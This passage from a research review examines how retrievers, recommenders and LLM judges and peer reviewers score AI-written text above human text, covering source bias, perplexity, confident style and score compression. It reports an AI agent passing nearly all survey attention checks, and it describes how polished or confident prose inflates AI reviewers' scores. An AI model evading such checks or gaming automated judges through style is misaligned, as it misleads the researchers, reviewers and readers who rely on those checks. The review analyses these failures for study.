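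Publication is a rough proxy for quality, because a paper posted in early 2024 had only a few months to get through peer review, and publication also depends on where authors submit and how persistent they are. Controlling for field and month of posting did not change the result. Kusumegi and colleagues then repeated the analysis on all 7,243 submissions to ICLR 2024, a leading machine-learning conference, using reviewers' scores as the measure of quality. They found the same reversal, and publication delays could not explain it because every submission had scores, whether or not it was accepted.

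The ICLR test cannot rule out that reviewers dislike prose that sounds like AI. If they do, a sound paper in that style would get low scores, and the reversal would partly reflect the reviewers' taste. Kusumegi and colleagues' AI detector used only abstracts, and they say it almost certainly missed authors who heavily edited AI text. Among the papers it flagged, the most complex may be those in which AI wrote the largest share. Complexity would then partly measure how much the authors relied on AI. The study is observational, so it cannot show that AI made any paper worse.

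This reversal is in a signal that readers use informally, not in a monitor, because journals do not use Flesch scores to decide which papers to accept. But an automated filter that learned from older papers to reward complex prose would favour the wrong AI-assisted papers.

### When polish costs almost nothing

Economists call an action a costly signal if it reveals something about a person because it is harder for some people than for others. In Michael Spence's 1973 model of the job market, employers can infer from a degree that an applicant is able, even if the course taught nothing useful, as long as less able people find the degree harder to complete.

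Polished prose can work the same way. Suppose a careful research team needs two days to polish a paper and a careless team needs ten, because the careless team first has to work out what its results mean. If polish is worth five days' work to either team, only the careful team will do it, so an editor can take polish as a sign of care. Once AI cuts the time to an hour for both, both teams will polish their papers, and polish will no longer help the editor tell them apart.

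This explains why a signal would fade, but not why it would reverse. A reversal requires either that weaker papers get more of the polish, perhaps because authors with thin results rely more heavily on AI, or that readers start to mark papers down for it. The old signal was also unfair to researchers who wrote in a second language, because good English was harder for them to write however sound their work. Kusumegi and colleagues found that authors posted between 36% and 60% more papers after they began using AI, depending on the archive, and the increase was generally largest for authors with Asian names.

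Attention checks, the questions that survey researchers use to catch careless respondents, have lost much of their value too. In *The potential existential threat of large language models to online survey research* (2025), Sean Westwood reports that an AI agent passed 99.8% of them.

Applicants who used AI for their admissions essays did not benefit overall, although essays have become easier to polish. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* analyses 7,462 applications to an American master's programme in public policy. By 2025, 56% of applicants had submitted at least one essay that GPTZero, a commercial detector, classed as AI-written, although the programme prohibited this. Rated quality rose after ChatGPT's release, mostly because grammar, style and clarity improved. Substance, such as answering the question and showing leadership, improved only modestly.

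In the 2023 and 2024 admissions rounds, each AI-written essay an applicant submitted was associated with a 7.7-percentage-point drop in the chance of admission. Adjusting for around 400 applicant characteristics, such as grades and test scores, reduced the drop to 1.5 points. It grew to 2.6 points when the researchers also adjusted for measured essay quality, which suggests that better writing had hidden part of the penalty. Applicants who used AI submitted 2.32 such essays on average, so their total drop was about 3.5 points, or 6 points with the adjustment for essay quality. The researchers could not rule out that some other difference between applicants explains the drop.

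The programme did not screen essays with AI detectors, but its staff could often recognise AI writing. The five admissions officers who rated essays for the study also judged how likely each one was to have come from AI, with an AUROC of 0.70. They gave lower marks to essays they suspected, even when measured quality was the same. Once the researchers controlled for suspicion, whether AI had written the essay made no detectable difference to the marks.

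If an automated score rose with these essays, its accuracy would depend on what it was meant to measure. The text did improve, but if the admissions office wants to know how well applicants write unaided, the score would have risen for people whose ability may not have changed. Teachers and mentors helped some applicants long before ChatGPT, so the essays were never a pure measure of that ability.

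## Search systems that rank machine-written documents higher

A search engine's target property is relevance, or how well a document answers the query. Users mostly see the order of the results, so a slightly inflated score can put an AI-written page above a human-written page with the same information. Researchers have found this bias, called source bias, in many but not all modern search models, and they disagree about its cause.

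### How a neural retriever ranks documents

A traditional search engine looks for documents that contain the words of the query. A neural retriever can also find documents that make the same point in other words. Its encoder, a neural network, converts the query and each document into a vector, a list of numbers (often 768 of them) that represents the text's content. In the usual design, the relevance score is the dot product of the two vectors:

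score = q₁d₁ + q₂d₂ + … + qₙdₙ

Suppose each vector has only two numbers, and the query's vector is (0.8, 0.6). A document with the vector (0.7, 0.7) scores 0.98, and one with (0.9, 0.1) scores 0.78. If rewording the first document moves its vector to (0.72, 0.7), the new version scores 0.996 and ranks above the original, even though it means the same thing.

Many encoders start out as language models such as BERT, which learned to fill in missing words. Developers then train them on queries paired with passages that people have labelled as relevant. Training raises the scores of these passages, known as positives, and lowers the scores of other passages, known as negatives. The most common training set is MS MARCO, a large collection of such pairs. Unsupervised retrievers learn without labels from text pairs that developers collect or generate automatically.

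### Testing with rewritten passages

*Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval* (Xion and Nejdl, 2026) credits Dai and colleagues with identifying source bias in 2024. In the standard test, a language model rewrites every human passage in a collection while keeping its meaning. Researchers then put both versions into one pool, run queries and see which version ranks higher.

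One measure of the result uses NDCG, which is high when relevant documents appear near the top. A relevant document at rank i adds 1 ÷ log₂(i + 1) to a total, which is then divided by the best possible total. Researchers calculate NDCG twice from the same list, first counting only human versions as relevant and then only AI versions. The relative difference is

relative Δ = 200% × (NDCG human − NDCG AI) ÷ (NDCG human + NDCG AI)

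The difference runs from −200 to +200, and negative values mean AI versions rank higher. (Xion and Nejdl print the formula with 100% in place of 200%, but their figures match the version above.) NDCG@1 considers only the top result, and NDCG@3 considers the top three. The difference tends to be largest at rank 1, because two versions of a passage often have similar scores and a tiny gap determines which comes first.

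The other measure, NDSR, is the weighted share of the top results that come from one source, regardless of relevance. In *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*, Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026) weight each rank as NDCG does and subtract the AI share from the human share. The result, ΔNDSR, runs from −1 (all AI) to +1 (all human). If AI passages take the first two of five places and human passages the other three, ΔNDSR@5 is −0.11.

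The two versions are meant to be equally relevant, so a consistent gap between their scores is an offset unrelated to relevance. The test cannot show how often an AI document would outrank a more relevant human one.

### The perplexity explanation

AI text usually has lower perplexity than human text, partly because language models tend to choose likely words. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Perplexity-Trap* that retrievers have learned to treat low perplexity as a sign of relevance. Researchers have suggested similar explanations for bias in LLM judges.

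Wang and colleagues had Llama 2 rewrite passages at different temperatures, a setting that controls how randomly the model chooses words. Lower temperatures produced text with lower perplexity, and the retriever ANCE scored that text higher. The correlation between average perplexity and average score was below −0.8 on all three collections they tested.

The rewrites could still have differed slightly in meaning, so the researchers drew a causal graph, in which each arrow is a direct effect:

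- source → perplexity → retriever's score
- document's meaning → perplexity
- document's meaning and query's meaning → true relevance → retriever's score

Meaning affects both perplexity and the score, so a plain correlation between the two could mislead. Wang and colleagues therefore predicted each document's perplexity from its source alone, then estimated how the score changed with this predicted perplexity. With only two sources, the estimate amounts to a ratio:

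β = (mean AI score − mean human score) ÷ (mean AI perplexity − mean human perplexity)

β is the difference in score between the AI and human versions divided by the difference in their perplexity. If the AI versions score 0.2 points higher and their perplexity is 10 lower, β is −0.02. Testing six retrievers on three collections gave 18 estimates of β. Of these, 16 were negative, and 10 of those were statistically significant. On SCIDOCS, a collection of scientific papers, only one of the six estimates was significant.

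The method works only if source affects the score solely through perplexity. But AI rewriting also changes passage length and word choice. If a retriever favours shorter passages, for example, the ratio will include that advantage in the estimated effect of perplexity. The estimates are therefore good evidence that source affects scores, but weaker evidence that perplexity is the reason.

Wang and colleagues also show mathematically, in a simplified model, that small changes to a document's vector that make its text more predictable also raise its relevance score. The result depends on several assumptions, including that relevance training leaves the encoder's language-modelling ability intact. They conclude that retrievers with better language modelling should rank more accurately and show more source bias.

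Their correction, Causal Diagnosis and Correction (CDC), subtracts the estimated effect of perplexity:

corrected score = score − β × perplexity

Because β is usually negative, this correction helps documents with high perplexity. Wang and colleagues estimated β from just 128 pairs in one general collection, DL19. On that collection's test queries, CDC reduced the bias of the TAS-B retriever from −49.2 to −10.0 (relative Δ at NDCG@3), but it moved ANCE from −21.0 to +35.0, so that ANCE favoured human text. On SCIDOCS, three retrievers that had shown almost no bias favoured human text by 23 to 29 points after the correction. Ranking accuracy mostly fell by less than two points, although a BERT retriever lost almost eight on a COVID-19 collection.

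### The training explanation

Xion and Nejdl point out that earlier studies had tested retrievers only after supervised relevance training. They tested E5, a widely used retriever, both before and after this training. On SciFact, a collection of scientific abstracts, unsupervised E5 ranked the relevant AI version first for 20.3% of queries and the human version first for 5.3%, a relative Δ of −117.2. On NQ320K, which pairs questions with Wikipedia passages, it ranked the AI version first for 19.7% and the human version first for 33.2%, a relative Δ of +51.0. The released E5 model, which had supervised training on several datasets including MS MARCO, scored −22.7 on SciFact and −29.4 on NQ320K. Supervised training had reduced a strong preference for AI text on SciFact and reversed a preference for human text on NQ320K.

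To isolate the effect of MS MARCO, Xion and Nejdl compared four unsupervised retrievers with versions trained on it. The table gives the relative Δ at NDCG@1.

| Retriever | SciFact, before | SciFact, after | NQ320K, before | NQ320K, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E5 | −117.2 | −37.7 | +51.0 | −17.2 |
| Contriever | +19.9 | −25.5 | +17.7 | −22.6 |
| AugTriever TQGen+ | −11.3 | −75.9 | −95.6 | +7.4 |
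| AugTriever Hybrid All | +8.4 | −71.4 | −91.3 | −5.3 |

Seven of the eight results favoured AI text after training, up from four before. Three of the eight moved towards human text, although Xion and Nejdl describe the shift towards AI text as consistent. Some models also became poor retrievers. On NQ320K, E5 ranked either correct version first for about 53% of queries before training and 25% after. Contriever is better evidence because it worked well before and after training and switched from favouring human text to favouring AI text on both collections.

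Huang and colleagues found a similar pattern in a larger test of 13 retrievers on 14 collections. All five retrievers trained mainly on relevance labels favoured AI text on every collection, although some of the differences were not statistically significant. General-purpose and unsupervised models had mixed preferences. They then trained three unsupervised retrievers on MS MARCO, and the number of results favouring AI text rose from 16 to 38 out of 42. Where a retriever had strongly favoured AI text before training, the preference often weakened, as with E5 on SciFact.

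These results also cast doubt on the predicted trade-off between accuracy and bias. BGE, a general-purpose model, ranked more accurately than ANCE on 13 of the 14 collections but favoured AI text on only seven, while ANCE favoured it on all 14. The comparison is imperfect because the models also differ in other ways.

Huang and colleagues trace the effect to the training labels. In MS MARCO, passages labelled as relevant have lower perplexity than the rest and slightly rarer words, and AI rewrites differ from human originals in the same two ways. One likely reason is that labelled passages more often come from edited sources. If M is a passage's meaning and A its surface features, such as fluency, the ideal score under this kind of training for a query q is

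score = ln[P₊(M | q) ÷ P₋(M | q)] + ln[P₊(A | q, M) ÷ P₋(A | q, M)] + C(q)

where P₊ and P₋ are the probabilities among positives and negatives, and C(q) is the same for every passage. The second term rewards style. Suppose 60% of positives are fluent but only 40% of negatives with the same meaning are. A fluent passage then gains ln(0.6 ÷ 0.4), or about 0.41, and a clumsy one loses as much.

If this is right, the bias should shrink when positives and negatives have a similar style. Huang and colleagues trained BERT retrievers with two kinds of negatives. The average ΔNDSR@5 was −0.023 when the negatives were other queries' positives, and −0.109 when they were passages that looked relevant but had no label. Using other queries' positives also made the task easier and the retrievers slightly less accurate, so style may not explain the whole difference.

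### What remains unexplained

The two explanations overlap, since relevance training could be what causes retrievers to favor low-perplexity text. But perplexity seems to account for only part of the bias. Huang and colleagues found correlations of only −0.033 to −0.021 between perplexity and score across about 57.6 million query–document pairs, though even a correlation this weak could determine which of two nearly identical passages ranks higher. When the team applied CDC to five retrievers on five collections, about 65% of the bias remained. Removing the average difference between AI and human vectors left about 51%.

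Xion and Nejdl measured perplexity with the retrievers themselves, by attaching BERT's word-prediction layer to each trained encoder. They then checked whether the lower-perplexity version in each pair also got the higher relevance score. It did in about half of the pairs, as expected by chance, and in only 42.2% for unsupervised Contriever on SciFact. The prediction layer was made for the original BERT and may not suit a retrained encoder, which could partly explain the result. But a poor fit would also cast doubt on Wang and colleagues' assumption that training leaves language modelling intact.

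Length explains some of the bias. The AI passages in Huang and colleagues' main test were usually shorter than the human ones, so they repeated it with longer AI versions. The average ΔNDSR@5 across the five relevance-trained retrievers shrank from −0.10 to −0.05. A different language model wrote the longer versions, so length may not be the only reason for the change.

The training explanation is also incomplete. When Xion and Nejdl trained the four unsupervised retrievers on human text from NQ320K instead of MS MARCO, all four favoured human text on that collection, with Contriever scoring +96.4. After training on AI rewrites of the same passages, Contriever scored −49.7. On both NQ320K and SciFact, every retriever favoured AI text more after training on AI rewrites than after training on human text. But the training passages came from the collections used in the test, so the retrievers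 may have learned the wording of particular passages instead of a general style. Relevance training also doesn't explain why unsupervised E5 strongly favoured AI text on one collection and human text on another.

### Image and video search

Source bias also appears in image search. Xu, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Invisible Relevance Bias*, took photographs with written captions, generated a matching AI image for each, and used the captions as search queries. Volunteers judged the photograph more relevant in about 46% of cases, the AI image more relevant in about 13%, and the two equal in the rest. But most of the six retrievers ranked AI images higher. On one collection, the relative Δ at NDCG@1 was −148.9 for FLAVA, between −13 and −24 for four others, and −0.7 for BEIT-3. These results are closer to pairwise reversal than those for text, because people more often found the lower-ranked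 item better. The near-zero result for BEIT-3 shows that a retriever can do this task with little bias.

Results for video are harder to interpret, because AI versions could rank higher by matching the query better. For *Generative Ghost*, Gao, Pang and colleagues (2025) generated AI versions of real videos, mostly from the real videos' captions, and used captions as search queries. The AI versions often matched these queries better. The retriever ALPRO ranked the right video first 24.1% of the time when it searched only real videos, and 37.0% of the time when it searched a set of AI videos instead.

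Gao and colleagues adjusted for this by estimating the difference expected from searching each source separately. After the adjustment, 9 of 12 comparisons still favoured AI videos at rank 1. All three exceptions involved InternVideo, the most accurate of the three retrievers on real videos, which favoured real videos over those from one of the two generators. Over the whole list of results, ALPRO's bias almost disappeared or reversed slightly on two of the four test sets, so the effect was strongest at the top of the rankings.

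### Real and fake news in a recommendation system

News recommenders also rank documents, but they use a reader's history instead of a query and are designed to predict what the reader will engage with, not what is true. Hu, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Generated Fake News Induces Truth Decay in News Ecosystem*, tested whether AI-written items change how well real news ranks against fake news.

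They used articles that the fact-checking site GossipCop had labelled real or fake, along with records of which articles 5,000 Twitter users had shared or commented on. Two recommenders, LSTUR and NRMS, each ranked lists of 20 human-written articles, half real and half fake. With LSTUR, real articles took 56.6% of the top five places and fake ones 43.4%, a relative advantage of 30.6% for real news. With NRMS, the advantage was 27.4%.

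The researchers then added an AI version of every article, which doubled each list to 40. The AI versions of real articles were always plain paraphrases. For fake articles, they tried a paraphrase, a rewrite meant to be more convincing, and a new article based on the original's title and main content. The table shows the advantage of real news in the top five.

| Recommender and AI model | Human articles only | Fake news paraphrased | Fake news made more convincing | Fake news newly written |
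|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTUR, Llama 3.1 | 30.6% | 13.5% | −0.8% | 13.7% |
| NRMS, Llama 3.1 | 27.4% | 9.4% | −0.6% | 8.9% |
| LSTUR, GPT-4o mini | 30.6% | 16.9% | 10.7% | 23.0% |
| NRMS, GPT-4o mini | 27.4% | 13.6% | 3.9% | 26.3% |

Real news lost ground in every case, but where fake news overtook it, the two were nearly tied. The fairest comparison is with paraphrased fake news, because real and fake articles then got the same treatment. Real news's advantage fell by 45% to 66%.

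Some of this drop may come from the longer lists. The top five is a quarter of a 20-item list but an eighth of a 40-item one, and real news's advantage was already smaller near the top. With LSTUR and human articles only, that advantage was 37.5% in the top ten and 30.6% in the top five. The study had no control with 20 extra human-written articles, which would have shown how much of the drop was due to AI.

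AI versions made up half of each list and took between 50.4% and 55.3% of the top five places, so the source bias was small. Hu and colleagues suggest that low perplexity helped AI-written fake news. But the newly written fake articles had the lowest perplexity, and they lowered the ranking of real news less than the rewrites meant to be more convincing did.

The newly written articles became a bigger problem when Hu and colleagues also added AI text to the recommenders' training data. As the share of AI text in that data grew, fake news eventually took more of the top five places than real news. This was a simulation based on one set of articles, without the moderation or fake-news detection that a real platform might use.

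## Language models judging machine-written against human-written work

An assistant that recommends products also ranks documents, but its language model reads the descriptions and picks one instead of comparing vectors. Some reviewers of research papers now get similar help from language models. In both tasks, researchers have found that models favour AI-written work more than people do. This looks partly like bias, but there are also other explanations.

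### Choosing between two descriptions of the same thing

In *AI–AI bias* (2025), Laurito, Davis and colleagues collected human-written descriptions of 109 products from an online shop, abstracts of 100 scientific papers and Wikipedia plot summaries of 250 films. Five language models each wrote competing texts. The researchers then showed the same models both texts and asked which product to recommend, which paper to use in a literature review or which film to buy. Both texts described the same item.

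Some of the models showed position bias, which is common in LLM judges. Llama 3.1, for example, picked the first of two product descriptions 73% of the time. Laurito and colleagues therefore presented every pair in both orders, so that position favoured neither source on average, but position bias can still hide a preference. If a model picks the first text in 80% of its choices regardless of content, and picks the AI text in 90% of the rest, it picks the AI text only 58% of the time overall (0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 90%). The models' real preference may therefore be stronger than the measured one.

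For comparison, 13 research assistants chose between the human texts and those by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 without knowing who or what wrote them. Six assistants judged each kind of item. The table shows how often people and language models chose the AI text.

| Item | GPT-4's text: people | GPT-4's text: models | GPT-3.5's text: people | GPT-3.5's text: models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Products | 36% | 89% | 29% | 66% |
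| Paper abstracts | 61% | 78% | 49% | 60% |
| Films | 58% | 70% | 57% | 56% |

The product result is the strongest sign of bias, because people mostly preferred the human descriptions and models mostly preferred GPT-4's. Careless reading by the human raters would not easily explain this. If GPT-4's description really was better in 89% of the pairs, and people decided all of those by tossing a coin, they would have chosen GPT-4's description at least 44.5% of the time, well above the actual 36%.

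The result for abstracts is different because people also preferred GPT-4's. Laurito and colleagues treat the share of human choices that went to GPT-4 as a plausible upper limit on what quality can explain, which would make the models' extra 17 points a sign of bias. But that share also depends on how reliably people notice which text is better. If GPT-4's abstract was better in 78% of pairs, a perfect judge would choose it in 78%. People who picked the better abstract only 70% of the time would choose GPT-4's in about 61% of pairs (0.78 × 0.7 + 0.22 × 0.3), which matches the observed share. The same calculation fits the film figures for GPT-4. Better writing and imperfect human judgment could therefore explain both results, though neither result rules out bias.

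The product texts were also the most closely matched in content. GPT-4 first reduced each shop description to a list of features, and the models wrote from that list. The models wrote abstracts from the whole paper, and the researchers limited the length because the AI abstracts would otherwise have been two to three times as long as the human ones. The models wrote film summaries from memory, given only a title and a year, and may have included different events from the human summaries, so a preference for one summary could be a preference for its content.

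*A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026), a re-analysis of the same data, found that the models shared a preference for AI text but showed no detectable extra preference for their own.

### Whether the AI text was simply better

In a published letter, *Addressing the broader implications of AI–AI bias in decision-making systems*, Yu (2025) questions whether the models were responding to AI authorship at all. The texts weren't labeled by author, so the models may have been responding to style. Yu adds that human texts, especially by amateurs, may be less polished than AI texts with the same substance, so part of the preference may be deserved. He suggests adding texts by human experts to the comparison.

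The original team answered in *Reply to Yu et al* (Kulveit, Laurito and colleagues, 2025). They point out that many of the human texts were already expert work, because online sellers often hire professionals to write product descriptions and researchers put a lot of effort into their abstracts. They accept that the models may have responded to style, but argue that prose style is poor evidence that a product is good.

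A seller who writes her own product description loses the sale whether the model recognises a human author or just prefers another style, but the remedy depends on which it is. Hiding authors' names would not correct a preference for style. Sellers could get round that preference by having a language model rewrite their descriptions, but Laurito and colleagues warn that this would in effect tax people who have to pay for AI help to be considered fairly.

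The reply relies on the human choices, which are the weakest part of the evidence. Laurito and colleagues call that part of the study preliminary and ask for larger samples. The human assistants may also have recognised AI prose and disliked it for that reason, which would make the human baseline too low and the models' bias look too large.

Wang, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?*, found some evidence of such an effect. Ten annotators, all familiar with language models, chose their favourite from one human text and two AI texts, or rejected all three. They picked the human text about half the time, and tended to prefer it in the collections where they could easily tell which text was human. Where this was harder, they picked an AI text in at least two-thirds of cases. Random picks would also give two-thirds, since two of the three texts were AI-written,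 so this is not good evidence that people liked the AI texts more. The collections also differed in quality. The annotators found the AI-written essays shallow and poorly connected, which would be a fair reason to prefer the human ones.

Language models do not favour AI text in every task. In Haverals and Martin's comparison of literary passages, the models chose the AI version only about half the time when it had no label.

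All five models in Laurito and colleagues' study date from 2024 or earlier. Newer models may judge differently, and they may write product descriptions that people like better. Repeating the experiment would therefore require collecting new human choices as well as testing new models.

### AI reviewers and AI-written papers

Research papers are a harder test, because a reviewer is supposed to judge the methods and evidence as well as the prose. In *LLM-REVal*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2025) simulated a conference with 100 human-written papers submitted to ICLR, ten on each of ten topics. For each paper, an AI system took the keywords, searched the literature, came up with an idea, designed experiments and wrote a competing paper. The system predicted the experiments' results instead of running them, and the researchers capped each predicted improvement at the size of the improvement in the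 matching human paper.

A review system built on GPT-5.5 then assessed every paper. Three simulated reviewers scored each paper out of 10, simulated authors replied, the reviewers revised their scores, and a simulated area chair (the senior reviewer who weighs the reviews) added a score. The system accepted papers with an average score of 6 or more. On a separate set of 100 human submissions, half of which the conference had accepted, the system made the same decision as the conference 80% of the time. Li and colleagues repeated the reviews with two other models.

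| Reviewer | Average score, human | Average score, AI | Human paper scored higher | AI paper scored higher | Human papers accepted | AI papers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 5.44 | 5.77 | 19% | 47% | 47% | 56% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 5.69 | 5.86 | 19% | 42% | 49% | 71% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5.65 | 5.79 | 29% | 43% | 47% | 71% |

AI papers scored at most a third of a point higher on average, but many papers scored close to 6, so a small difference could decide whether the system accepted them. Gemini's average difference was the smallest of the three, yet it accepted 24 more AI papers than human ones.

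To see whether the AI papers deserved their scores, Li and colleagues took the 15 pairs in which the AI paper's lead was largest, about 0.8 points on average. Two annotators with graduate-level training in computer science judged each pair without knowing who wrote the papers. They considered the human paper stronger in 56.7% of judgments, the AI paper stronger in 33.3%, and the two tied in the rest. The annotators thus disagreed with the AI reviewer's ranking of these pairs more often than they agreed with it, which suggests pairwise reversal.

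These percentages come from only 30 judgments: 17 for the human paper, 10 for the AI paper and three ties. A split of 17 to 10 could easily arise by chance. The choice of pairs also exaggerates the disagreement, because the largest leads are partly due to random errors that favored the AI paper. Even a reviewer with no bias would look worse on such pairs than on a random sample. The check therefore gives no reliable estimate of how often the AI reviewer was wrong across all 100 pairs.

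The AI papers reported predicted results and had no experimental evidence for their claims, so as research they deserved far lower scores than they got. But a reviewer, human or model, cannot know this from the manuscript alone. The experiment therefore tests how AI reviewers respond to plausible manuscripts, and provides little evidence about how they would treat AI research with real experiments.

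### How far style alone can move a review

Rewriting a paper without changing its results is a cleaner test of whether style affects its score. When Li and colleagues had a language model polish human papers paragraph by paragraph, the average score rose from 5.69 to 5.94 after it had polished 40% of the text. Some of that rise may be deserved, since clearer writing makes a paper more useful. The study also had a model revise low-scoring papers in response to their reviews, and their scores rose too. Annotators found that these revisions dealt with 81 of the 174 criticisms that changes to the text could address, so at least some of the improvement was real.

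Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Style over Substance?*, changed one feature of style at a time. They had Claude Opus 5 rewrite 504 ICLR 2026 submissions in a more confident style and in a more cautious one, telling it to leave the scientific content alone. All six AI reviewers gave the higher score to the confident version more often than to the cautious one. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the most lopsided preference. It scored the confident version higher for 40% of papers and the cautious version higher for 6%, with ties for the rest. For 21.0% of papers it would have accepted only the confident version, and for 2.8% only the cautious one. Rewrites that imitated native and non-native English made no significant difference with any reviewer.

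Most of the effect seems to be a penalty for caution. The cautious versions had 13.6 hedging expressions per thousand words, compared with 1.5 in the originals and 0.8 in the confident versions. All six reviewers scored the cautious versions significantly below the originals, but only two scored the confident versions significantly above them. Heavy hedging also slightly changes a claim, so the versions may have differed in content as well as style. Because a model wrote both the cautious and the confident versions, the experiment shows that AI reviewers respond to style, but not that they favour AI authors.

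Tone may put some human papers at a disadvantage. Li and colleagues paired papers about the failures, risks or limits of AI models with papers that proposed new methods and had the same scores from human reviewers. The three AI reviewers scored the first group 0.31 to 0.48 points lower. Human papers with more negative keywords in the abstract also tended to score lower. AI-written abstracts kept a positive tone however many negative keywords they contained, and AI-written papers with more of these keywords scored higher. Li and colleagues suspect this happens because developers train models to give positive responses, but they did not test this.

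### An apparent preference in real peer review

The largest study of real reviews found much less sign of favouritism. In *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026) analysed more than 125,000 paper-review pairs from the machine-learning conferences ICLR, NeurIPS and ICML. They classed a paper or review as AI-assisted if its word frequencies suggested that a language model had produced more than 15% of the text. Their main analysis uses ICLR 2024 and 2025, because ICLR also publishes the papers it rejects.

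| Average rating | Human review | AI-assisted review | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human paper | 5.12 | 5.37 | 0.25 |
| AI-assisted paper | 4.15 | 4.78 | 0.63 |

AI-assisted reviews were kinder to both kinds of paper, but they seemed especially kind to AI-assisted ones. To measure the extra kindness, Sharma and colleagues fitted this equation:

rating = β₀ + β₁P + β₂R + β₃(P × R) + adjustment for research area

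P is 1 for an AI-assisted paper and 0 for a human one, and R is coded the same way for the review. β₂ is what a human paper gains from an AI-assisted review, and β₃ is how much more an AI-assisted paper gains from the same kind of review. The estimate of β₃ was 0.376 points (95% confidence interval 0.221 to 0.532), which looks like clear evidence of favouritism.

But this equation compares ratings of different papers. If the AI-assisted papers that received AI-assisted reviews happened to be better than those that received only human reviews, β₃ would be positive even with no favouritism. Sharma and colleagues therefore compared the two kinds of review of the same paper, using 10,945 papers that had at least one of each. Ratings in the AI-assisted reviews were higher by 0.340 points for AI-assisted papers and by 0.244 points for human papers. The difference between these gaps, 0.096 points,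 was smaller than the earlier estimate of favouritism and just short of the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.058).

They then set aside one human review of each paper and used its rating to sort the papers by quality. The extra leniency was 0.04 points for the weakest group, 0.08 and −0.09 for the two middle groups, and 0.37 for the strongest. None of these figures was statistically significant, and the strongest group contained only 29 AI-assisted papers.

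This does not rule out favouritism, because the two middle groups had only 66 and 65 AI-assisted papers and the test could have missed a modest effect. When Sharma and colleagues fitted their equation separately to each quality group, they still found a significant β₃ of about half a point in the middle range, although this again compared different papers.

### How compressed scores help weak papers

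Sharma and colleagues' explanation is that AI-assisted reviews are generous to weak papers in general. Among papers that a held-out human review scored 3 or less, AI-assisted reviews gave scores about 0.4 to 0.5 points higher than the other human reviews did. The gap disappeared for better papers. AI-assisted papers made up 6.2% of the weakest group but only 2.2% of the strongest, so they benefited more often from this generosity.

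The effect was much larger when Sharma and colleagues had GPT-4o review papers without a person involved. It gave nearly all of them a 6 or a 7, whatever their quality. This is score compression, in which the monitor uses only a small part of its scale, so good and bad work get similar marks.

Compression can look like favouritism. Suppose human reviewers give weak papers a 3 and strong papers a 7, while an AI reviewer gives every paper 6.5. A weak paper then scores 3.5 points higher with the AI reviewer, and a strong one scores 0.5 lower. If half of the human papers are weak, the human papers gain 1.5 points on average. If three-quarters of the AI-assisted papers are weak, those papers gain 2.5. The AI reviewer appears to favour AI-assisted papers by one point, although it gave every paper the same score.

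GPT-4o's reviews of ICLR 2025 papers followed this pattern. GPT-4o rated AI-assisted papers 2.25 points higher than people did and human papers 1.62 points higher, a difference of 0.625. Among accepted papers, few of which were weak, the gaps were 0.67 and 0.71 points and no longer differed significantly.

This kind of compression gives AI and human papers of equal quality the same score, so it is not inversion as defined here. A conference that relied on these scores would still accept many weak papers, and a disproportionate number of them would be AI-assisted. Reviewers who used AI seem to have corrected much of the problem, because their ratings were only about a quarter to a third of a point above those of other reviewers.

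GPT-4o was lenient in some roles but stricter than the conference when deciding which papers to accept. When Sharma and colleagues gave it the reviews of 230 papers and asked for a final decision on each, it accepted 19.1%, while the conference had accepted 46.5%.

Newer models have not all behaved like GPT-4o. Zhu, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *When Your Reviewer is an LLM*, tested GPT-5-mini on 1,441 papers. It overrated papers with low human scores and came closer to the human scores on highly rated papers, even though its instructions included an example paper for each possible score. Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez (2026), in *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?*, found that results varied by model on 300 ICLR 2026 submissions. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 matched the human reviewers' median scores of 4 for rejected papers and 6 for accepted ones. Gemini 3.1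 Pro's medians were 6 and 8, so of the three models, only Gemini was lenient towards rejected papers.

None of the three models scored papers chosen for talks significantly higher than papers chosen for posters, the less selective category. Human reviewers did, with medians of 6.5 for talks and 5.33 for posters. The reviewers had an advantage in this comparison, because the conference based its decisions partly on their reviews, and each paper's human score was an average of several ratings. But none of the models ever used the top or bottom of the scale, so their scores are still somewhat compressed. This compression now seems to affect the best papers too, since GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored the papers chosen for talks lower than people did.

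Leniency also varies with how researchers set up the reviews. GPT-5.5 gave human papers an average score of 5.44 in Li and colleagues' simulation, but it gave Macharla Vasu and colleagues' rewritten papers an average of only about 3.6, even though the conference had accepted a larger share of the originals.

### Why both studies can be right

Li and colleagues found that AI reviewers scored AI papers higher than human ones, while Sharma and colleagues found little evidence of special treatment. Score compression, in which a reviewer gives every paper nearly the same mark, cannot explain the first result on its own. It can bring a weak paper level with a strong one, but it would not put the weak one ahead, and in Li and colleagues' simulation the AI papers came out ahead with all three reviewers. Either the AI papers were better manuscripts, or the reviewers favored something about the way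 they were written. The human judgments weakly support the second explanation.

The two studies also examined different papers and different reviewers. In the simulation, a language model wrote each AI paper in full, whereas people probably wrote most of the AI-assisted papers at the real conferences and used a model for only part of the text. If AI reviewers do score AI prose higher, a paper with less of it should gain less. Polishing 40% of a human paper added only a quarter of a point in the simulation, so the gain from lighter use could be too small for Sharma and colleagues to detect with so few AI-assisted papers in each quality group.

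In the simulation, the model's score also decided the outcome, whereas at the conferences a person chose the final rating and may have used the model only to expand notes or tidy up the wording. That person could overrule a model that scored a paper too highly for its polished prose. The conference results are therefore weak evidence of what would happen if AI reviewers worked alone on papers written entirely by AI.

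ICML 2026 asked authors and reviewers whether they wanted conservative or permissive rules on the use of language models, and matched them accordingly. Sharma and colleagues object that this could get more weak AI-assisted papers accepted, because it sends them to the reviewers most likely to use AI. This could happen even if those reviewers were lenient towards weak papers in general and did not favour AI writing.

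## Language models judging their own output

Developers often have one language model compare answers from several models, and the judge's own answers may be among them. Early studies found that GPT-4, then the leading judge, favoured its own answers. But a good model should often prefer its own answers, because they are often better. Studies that account for differences in answer quality have found less self-preference, as well as judges that undervalue their own answers.

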